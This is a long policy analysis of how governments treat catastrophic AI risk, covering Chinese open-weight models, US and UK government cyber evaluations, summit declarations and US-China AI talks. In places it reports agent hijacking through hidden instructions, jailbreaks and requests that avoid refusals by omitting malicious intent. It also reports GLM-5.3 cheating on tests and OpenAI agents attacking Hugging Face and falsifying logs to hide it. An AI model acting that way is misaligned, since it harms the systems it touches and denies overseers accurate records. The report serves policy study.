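Countries that want to run the largest Chinese models are more exposed. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far over the threshold. Few governments own enough chips to run models of that size, and many would rent chips from a global cloud company. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited by Shivam, expects the new paperwork to delay or prevent those partnerships.

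Companies may also close their models without a government order. Meta decided that its Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release in its current form after its biological and chemical capabilities reached the company's "high risk" level in tests before safeguards were applied. Llama was the most common base for sovereign models, used in 14 of the 36 cases consensusdrift counted, so a safety decision at Meta can leave a ministry in Riyadh or Jakarta looking for a new supplier.

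The June order and the October draft strengthen the argument for training a model from scratch, as about 40 per cent of the model projects in the index now do, and for sharing the cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that several together could keep a meaningful choice. South Korea's elimination of Naver shows one difficulty with sharing, because governments that insist on national weights may not accept a neighbour's either.

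### What silence about catastrophic risk means

In the documents described here, no government says it has considered the danger of catastrophic risk and rejected it, and none ridicules people who fear extinction, as Trump has. India comes closest to disagreeing, but its objection is to the remedy. Its IT ministry listed loss of control as a risk and still decided against a new law.

Japan's silence on catastrophic risk is easier to explain by its priorities, since the government backed the G7 code but wanted its own law to get more people using AI. South Korea wrote catastrophic risk into law, with a high threshold that fits its wish to protect an industry that is trying to catch up. The threshold could also reflect a sincere belief that only much larger models are dangerous. Singapore addresses the risk by paying for research and publishing guidance, which suits a small state that could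 not force a foreign developer to do much.

The record is inconclusive for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Their published principles are general, and neither country has an elected legislature with full powers where ministers must defend their choices. Both also need American export licences for chips, which gives their officials a reason not to criticise Washington's approach publicly, whatever they believe.

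Public funding for models built on Chinese weights is just as hard to interpret. The subsidy for Rakuten does not show whether Japanese officials examined DeepSeek V3 and found its risks acceptable or never assessed them.

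## What government tests of open-weight models have found

A few governments test open-weight models themselves and publish the results. American and British testers agree that the strongest open models trail the best closed ones, by roughly four to eight months in the first half of 2026. On one kind of cyber task, a Chinese model released that August may have caught up with an American model that Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. The reports also cover hijacked agents and political censorship, which are much less relevant to catastrophic risk.

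### DeepSeek in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the American federal testing body, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The testers also tried to get the models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also tried agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as hiding malicious instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or website. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment,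 hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. In a later test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 per cent when they were in English.

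Only some of these findings bear on catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone attack a power grid is a misuse problem. A hijacked agent mainly harms the person or business using it, although the damage could be serious if the business runs a power grid. Censorship matters to a student reading about Chinese history, but it doesn't help anyone make a weapon. An official who cites all of these findings to call a model "unsafe" is combining problems that need different remedies.

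### How testers turn scores into months

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models by finding the values that best fit all the results, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI found that the older American model with the closest score to V4 Pro's was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

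V4 Pro's estimated lag behind American models depends on which tasks are used to measure it. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved an estimated 32 per cent of one set of cyber tasks, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tasks that were unlikely to be in V4 Pro's training data.

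Two more reports came out in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for overall and cyber ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each attempted five times. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack by itself.

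| Tester | Open-weight model | Type of task | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
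| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

UK AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates V4 Pro's lag, because on the main cyber range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier.

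These comparisons leave out price, which matters to an attacker who can keep trying. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Testers disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up overall. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap, with an independent index that shows a roughly steady one. Neither contradicts the British finding, since UK AISI measured only cyber ability. Also, if the best models are improving faster than before, the difference in ability can grow while the lag stays at eight months.

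### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, relies heavily on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

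Across 41 vulnerabilities, K3 earned 32 per cent of the available credit, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 did not fully succeed on any of them, while the strongest models fully succeeded on an average of 20. On a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

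The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected network would be harder to attack. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also limited which tests the testers could run. The ExploitBench scores are less exact than they look, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent two weeks earlier.

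Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing exploits.

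Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic is a rival company and benefits commercially if customers distrust open models, but CAISI and the Japanese institute also found GLM-5.3 to be a strong model.

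### What a lag means for a rule

Suppose a government had decided in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that any model equally good at writing exploits must have safeguards that users can't remove. UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months implies that an open model might reach that level between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. A rule that took six months to write would have been ready in October, too late for GLM-5.3, the first release it was meant to cover.

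The example fits the estimate closely, but UK AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match April's unusually large advances. The lag describes how long earlier open models took to catch up with earlier closed ones, so Z.ai might still have needed a year.

It is also uncertain whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance, but equal scores on one part of one browser don't establish equal ability elsewhere. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular, a private evaluator. The model carried out some multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it violated its instructions. A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the model cheated on some answers. However, Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers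 used GLM-5.3 to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read a visitor's files. Cheating can't explain that result, but for some kinds of attack the model's lag behind Mythos Preview may still be longer than four and a half months.

Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview before announcing it, so a government that learned of the model during testing would have had more time to act than one that learned of it from the announcement. Even then, a rule made in Washington or London would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing in China.

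UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which seems a more realistic use of it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once software makers had fixed a vulnerability and users had installed the update, someone with GLM-5.3 could not exploit it.

### Why a weak score is not proof of safety

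Reassuring test results can also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 achieved no complete exploits in the July tests. In its model description, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that the new version uses the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a huge body of text. Z.ai also reports that this training more than doubled the scores on exploitation benchmarks.

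Another company or a foreign intelligence service might have been able to make the same improvement to GLM-5.2, but a lone criminal would lack Z.ai's expertise, data and computing power. The CAISI and UK AISI scores are lower bounds on what the models can do, because CAISI tested the American and Chinese models with their built-in refusals in place and UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

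Weaker models can also do damage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites public accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A skilled person may have supplied most of the ability, and tests of a model working alone would not measure what it can do with such a person's help.

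Tests of refusals have a similar weakness, because an attacker can avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason for a request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even after a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

The evidence on biological weapons is more limited. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer could therefore count as a safety failure without helping a novice build a weapon. The GLM-5.2 report includes no tests for loss of control.

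### Why a poor security score is not proof of intent

DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 led some readers to suspect a deliberate weakness, though a simpler explanation is that DeepSeek spent less effort on resisting attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was never hijacked by the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried, although it withstood newly designed attacks less well than the American closed models. This suggests that the Chinese government had not told Z.ai to make its model easy to hijack.

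The comparison also doesn't separate nationality from openness. In its July 2026 security tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with all the protections their customers get, including separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, and Z.ai's hosted service might have done better. The tests fairly measure what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 receives, but they can't show whether Chinese developers care less about security than American ones.

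The state's influence is easier to infer in political censorship. Chinese regulators require domestic AI services to keep out prohibited content, and Kimi K2 Thinking was most censored in Chinese. But this shows only that the developer followed rules about speech, not whether officials would tolerate a model that helps terrorists.

### Whether national interest shapes the tests

CAISI's instructions are openly political and include looking for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they proved American dominance. The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has its own agenda.

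The instructions clearly influence which questions CAISI asks. It measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, but has published no similar measure for American official positions. There is less sign that politics distorted the scores. CAISI reproduced some of the developers' own results to check its set-up, and it has published findings that favour Chinese models. Although it reported in 2025 that an American model was 35 per cent cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI, using its own tasks, reached the same four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 on cyber skills.

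Chinese developers also choose what to measure. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with two universities and several Chinese security companies, and they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The article presents this as a gain for defence, while Anthropic's researchers, who measured much the same skill, emphasised how many attacks the model could build. Z.ai's trial was a developer's test, so it doesn't show how the Chinese government assessed the danger.

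Politicians have used opposite test results to argue against relying on foreign AI. In 2025 Lutnick argued that such reliance was dangerous because DeepSeek was far behind. In November 2026 the House committees warned against dependence on Chinese models because they were now so close, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their main example was GLM-5.3's resemblance to a model announced five months earlier, which still suggests a lead of about five months. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American decisions rarely depend on such numbers, because nobody has said how large a lead would be enough.

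## What states have signed, refused and negotiated

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration warning that AI could do catastrophic harm. No summit declaration they have both signed since repeats that warning. Later texts deal mostly with access, growth and trust, and discussion of the most serious dangers has moved to talks between the two governments. By early December 2026 those talks had produced an agreement to set up an alert channel, but no public rules for using it.

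### The four summit declarations

At Bletchley Park, Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, including the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They were especially worried about deliberate harm involving cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned unintentional harm from problems controlling systems that don't follow human intent. They promised to study these risks together but not to restrict any model, and they did not discuss open weights.

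In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific about what a dangerous model might do. It might, for example, help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers called these risks "severe" rather than "catastrophic", but they agreed to work out thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

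Sixteen companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), made a separate promise in Seoul. Each would set and publish its own risk thresholds, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise made no exception for open-weight models.

The governments were supposed to have common thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but published none. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement there about digital divides, jobs, energy use and market concentration. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". On severe risks, they praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' promises.

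The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, apparently for different reasons. Vice President Vance had just attacked excessive regulation. A British government spokesman complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. A government can therefore refuse to sign because it wants less said about danger or because it wants more.

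More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It covers access to computing power, skills and economic growth, and relies on voluntary initiatives. Its signatories supported secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and saw a use for open-source applications where appropriate. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected global governance of AI. This did not contradict the US endorsement, because the declaration created no such governance.

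| Declaration | United States | China | On catastrophic risk | On open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm from misuse or failures of control | No position |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Severe risks from weapons and evasion of oversight, with thresholds to follow | No separate rule |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Praise for the earlier summits | AI should be "open", in a broad sense |
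| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | General support for security and trust | Favourable to open-source applications |

The change is partly due to the growing number of signatories. Most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer, and their governments had more to gain from cheap access to AI than from thresholds for models they could not build. The hosts' priorities also contributed, since France wanted investment and India wanted wider access.

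Governments still study severe risks, though they have stopped writing about them in declarations. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of Bletchley, still covers these risks in detail. Seoul led to a network of government testing bodies that includes the United States and Britain but not China. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name and called it a network for measurement, evaluation and science, but they still test models together.

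### The United Nations resolutions, panel and dialogue

At the United Nations, the United States and China have agreed more easily on using AI for development than on addressing its dangers. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities, which the United States co-sponsored. Each resolution had well over 100 sponsors and passed without a vote.

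Both resolutions leave out military uses. The American one calls on states not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights, which could cover a biased benefits system as easily as a dangerous frontier model. Neither has a warning comparable to the one in the Bletchley Declaration, so a state could support both without having a policy on catastrophic risk.

The clearest United Nations language on open models is in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. It lists "open artificial intelligence models" among the digital public goods that help societies develop, alongside open-source software and open data. It says these goods should comply with privacy and other applicable law, but doesn't address what should happen if a model is too dangerous to publish.

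The Compact also called for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and may assess evidence but not prescribe policy. Its mandate also excludes military AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American officials objected that the United Nations was overstepping its role.

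All United Nations members could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that it drew more than 1,500 written submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first while governments prioritised capacity building (training people and providing the computers and data a country needs to use AI). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for this. More than 20 governments nominated training centres for a related network.

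The difference between the two groups also helps explain the summit texts. A health ministry that can't afford computing power has an immediate problem, while runaway AI is a possible problem that a company in another country would cause. But a global disaster would also harm the governments with the least influence over frontier developers, and the capacity they are asking for would do little to prevent one.

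States have signed one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, whose signatories include Britain, the European Union and the United States. It requires them to assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't apply to national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and sets no limit on the capabilities of frontier models.

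### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and Xi celebrated the body in his Shanghai speech the next day. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the reported founders.

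WAICO is based in Shanghai and is independent of the United Nations, though its founders invoke the principles of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the organisation some recognition.

Xi's practical offers in Shanghai concern access to AI, and none is a programme for testing frontier models or preventing their misuse. China will provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and open cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that 30 countries will also get a Chinese AI weather tool that gives early warning of disasters.

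People disagree about what China wants from WAICO. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that it could be seen as a response to the American-led Pax Silica bloc, which Japan, Britain and India have joined. On this view, China wants to shape standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. A more favourable view is that WAICO offers almost exactly what Guterres's fund would pay for, so the two could work together.

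Graylin agrees with the critics about China's intent and with the optimists about the organisation's content. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and help develop its evaluation standards. In conversations at a conference in Shanghai, he also heard unprompted support for an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the United Nations. These conversations show some interest among Chinese specialists but are not an official offer.

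### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China have discussed catastrophic risk more directly with each other than in these large meetings. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to begin AI talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the only formal round of talks during Biden's presidency.

Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the talks went badly. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese officials treated it as an academic matter and soon turned to American export controls. China's statement at the time also recorded a protest against American restrictions.

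Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials saw any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". He also thought they cared less about extreme risks because China was focused on using AI in industry, while American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claimed. He says its companies were behind because they lacked computing power.

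The timing gives Remler some support. Four months after Geneva, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its account of loss of control, so some Chinese experts must have been taking the idea seriously while the diplomats dismissed it. The diplomats may not have known of this work, or may have preferred not to discuss it with a government that was restricting China's supply of chips.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments recorded that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the leaders affirmed. The understanding does not forbid using AI to spot missiles in an early-warning system, which would be part of command and control, as long as a person decides whether to fire.

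Neither side agreed to inspections, and neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so both gave up little by agreeing. Sullivan still valued the agreement as "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

### The three summits of 2026

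Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed that. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China on other sensitive subjects, but that its form was undecided. After the visit, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance, according to Ng and Chan.

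China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade talks, in the United States in September, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News reported that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which are stock diplomatic terms that reveal little about what the officials discussed.

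Xi then visited Washington for a summit. When it ended on 26 September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Trump told reporters the same day that he was "not looking to open it up", because the United States was ahead by at least a year. American officials may struggle to exchange much about how they test advanced models if the president wants to keep the technology closed to China.

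Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China had threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China called for coordination on AI safety and for human control of the technology. The account did not mention the chip dispute, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump used the visit to warn against regulation, and Euronews contrasted the two leaders' positions in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

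### Where the two governments' accounts differ

The governments agree that they want a channel for AI incidents, but they disagree about several details.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| First meeting | Planned for November 2026 | Held in September 2026 |
| Purpose of the incident channel | Prompt warnings about serious incidents | Communication about AI-related incidents |
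| Topics | Runaway agents, weapons capabilities reaching non-state groups, and testing | Risks and benefits |
| Human control | People involved in every military decision that AI makes | AI to remain under human control |

The dispute over what to call the US-China talks is mostly symbolic. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's name for them. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted by Mint.

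The United States and China disagree about which meeting was the first round of their AI dialogue, which affects how much progress they appear to have made. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* follows the American account, in which the November talks would be the first round. China would count them as the second. Most likely, officials discussed AI at the trade talks, and only China treated that discussion as the start of the formal dialogue.

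Most of the detail about the agenda comes from one American, Bessent. He said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. He added pre-release testing in his New York speech of 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's published summaries mention only risks and benefits. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was ready to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations at the centre of global governance, according to Xinhua. The Trump administration opposes giving the UN that role.

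The largest difference is over military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks includes this agreement. Rediff (2026) compares Bessent's account with the Chinese news agency's, in which Xi told Trump only that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

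Xi had long used that phrase about AI in general, so China may not regard the Shenzhen exchange as a new commitment. The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons has a firmer basis because both governments published it. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, nobody has defined what counts as a major military action. The Czech Centrum.cz report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. A swarm of armed drones might be allowed under the first reading but not the second.

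Both countries have also avoided written commitments on military AI elsewhere. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but the United States and China did not. China was more willing to endorse a general aim. On 25 November, its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, United Daily News reported. The statement did not specify which weapons or decisions the rules should cover.

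### Whether the dialogue has met

The November round was supposed to follow quickly. Experts told the American broadcaster VOA they expected it during or around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said before leaving that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri's (2026) opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the meeting as planned for that month.

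Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on 27 November. Officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the talks. By China's count, the dialogue has met once, in September. The United States does not count that meeting, and no other had been publicly confirmed by early December.

The channel's status is just as uncertain. In September the two governments said they would establish it, and on 10 November Bessent said they were doing so. But after Shenzhen, The Straits Times wrote that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation were unclear. Neither government has said publicly that the channel is working.

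The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit of large economies at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Enikos' *G20*, a Greek report published on 4 December, gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi expect to meet there. A new G20 agreement on AI risk looks less likely, because the US had already cut back the agenda by July, according to Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

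### What an incident channel needs

A government can only warn another about an incident it knows about. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked the site between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not realise they were probably responsible until 20 July. The agents had also falsified logs to hide their activity. If they had disrupted a hospital in Shanghai instead, Chinese investigators might have seen an attack from American servers, and for a week American officials could not have told them it was an accident. A reporting law would have helped only after OpenAI understood what had happened, so companies also need to monitor their agents well enough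 to recognise an incident quickly.

Existing reporting duties cover parts of this. Chinese cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. These would cover a successful attack on a Chinese hospital, but perhaps not an agent that escaped supervision in a laboratory and did no damage. A California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, which is far too slow for a hotline. No general federal law appears to require such reports, and under the White House Accord a company's auditors report to its own board.

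The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests doing so when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Officials might never have mentioned the Hugging Face attack under Chan's threshold, although it was the clearest warning so far of what such agents can do. But Triolo's might require them to report so many minor intrusions that the other side stops paying attention.

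Deliberate attacks are harder to include. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes them from accidents during research. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly, so that the other side knows the harm was unintended. It has no such reason to report an attack by its own intelligence service, and if a criminal was responsible, it may not be able to prove it. The channel seems best suited to accidents, at least at first.

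A line between political offices is not enough, because someone also has to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had ways to reach each other. Triolo expects each country to need technical staff to answer, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutes. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders quickly.

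The choice of negotiators is a related weakness. Bessent and He Lifeng also lead the trade talks, and the current truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks could stop too, just when suspicion is high and a quick explanation would be most valuable. Having technical agencies run the channel might protect it.

Graylin reports a proposal from a session in Shanghai that would let the two sides cooperate without much trust. They would agree on common names for types of incident, a standard reporting form and levels of urgency, while keeping their own laws. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted signals and rules for ships that came close to each other and agreed to review incidents every year. It worked between adversaries because each navy could see when the other broke the rules. An AI agreement would be harder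 to check, because a government may never learn that the other failed to report an escaped agent.

A report could also reveal an unpatched vulnerability or an unreleased model's capabilities. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could limit a first warning to the time, the affected systems and whether the harm is continuing, which would be enough for defenders to act.

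Even a well-run channel would miss some incidents. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, and a channel between the US and China would not have alerted the Australian government. Incidents involving open-weight models can also be hard to trace. If someone runs a modified Chinese model on rented servers in Europe, the model's developer has no logs to examine, and neither the American nor the Chinese government may know who is responsible.

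Abiri argues that governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would suit open-weight models better than an incident channel does, because they would apply before the weights are published. But each government would also have to discuss rules for its own companies, which the Trump administration has been reluctant to do even domestically.

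### Shared concern or cheap diplomacy

The record supports the idea that the US and Chinese governments' fears are converging, up to a point. In 2024 Chinese diplomats wouldn't discuss runaway AI for long, and in early 2025 the Trump administration did not want to continue the talks. By September 2026 both governments had agreed to talk regularly and to warn each other about incidents. The change followed the arrival of Mythos, and the agents' attacks that summer gave officials real cases to discuss.

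American and Chinese specialists had already found some common ground in unofficial talks. R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on seven years of these talks and describes shared concerns about AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks. Bessent's list of possible topics is similar, so the governments are unlikely to have invented the whole agenda to give their leaders something to announce.

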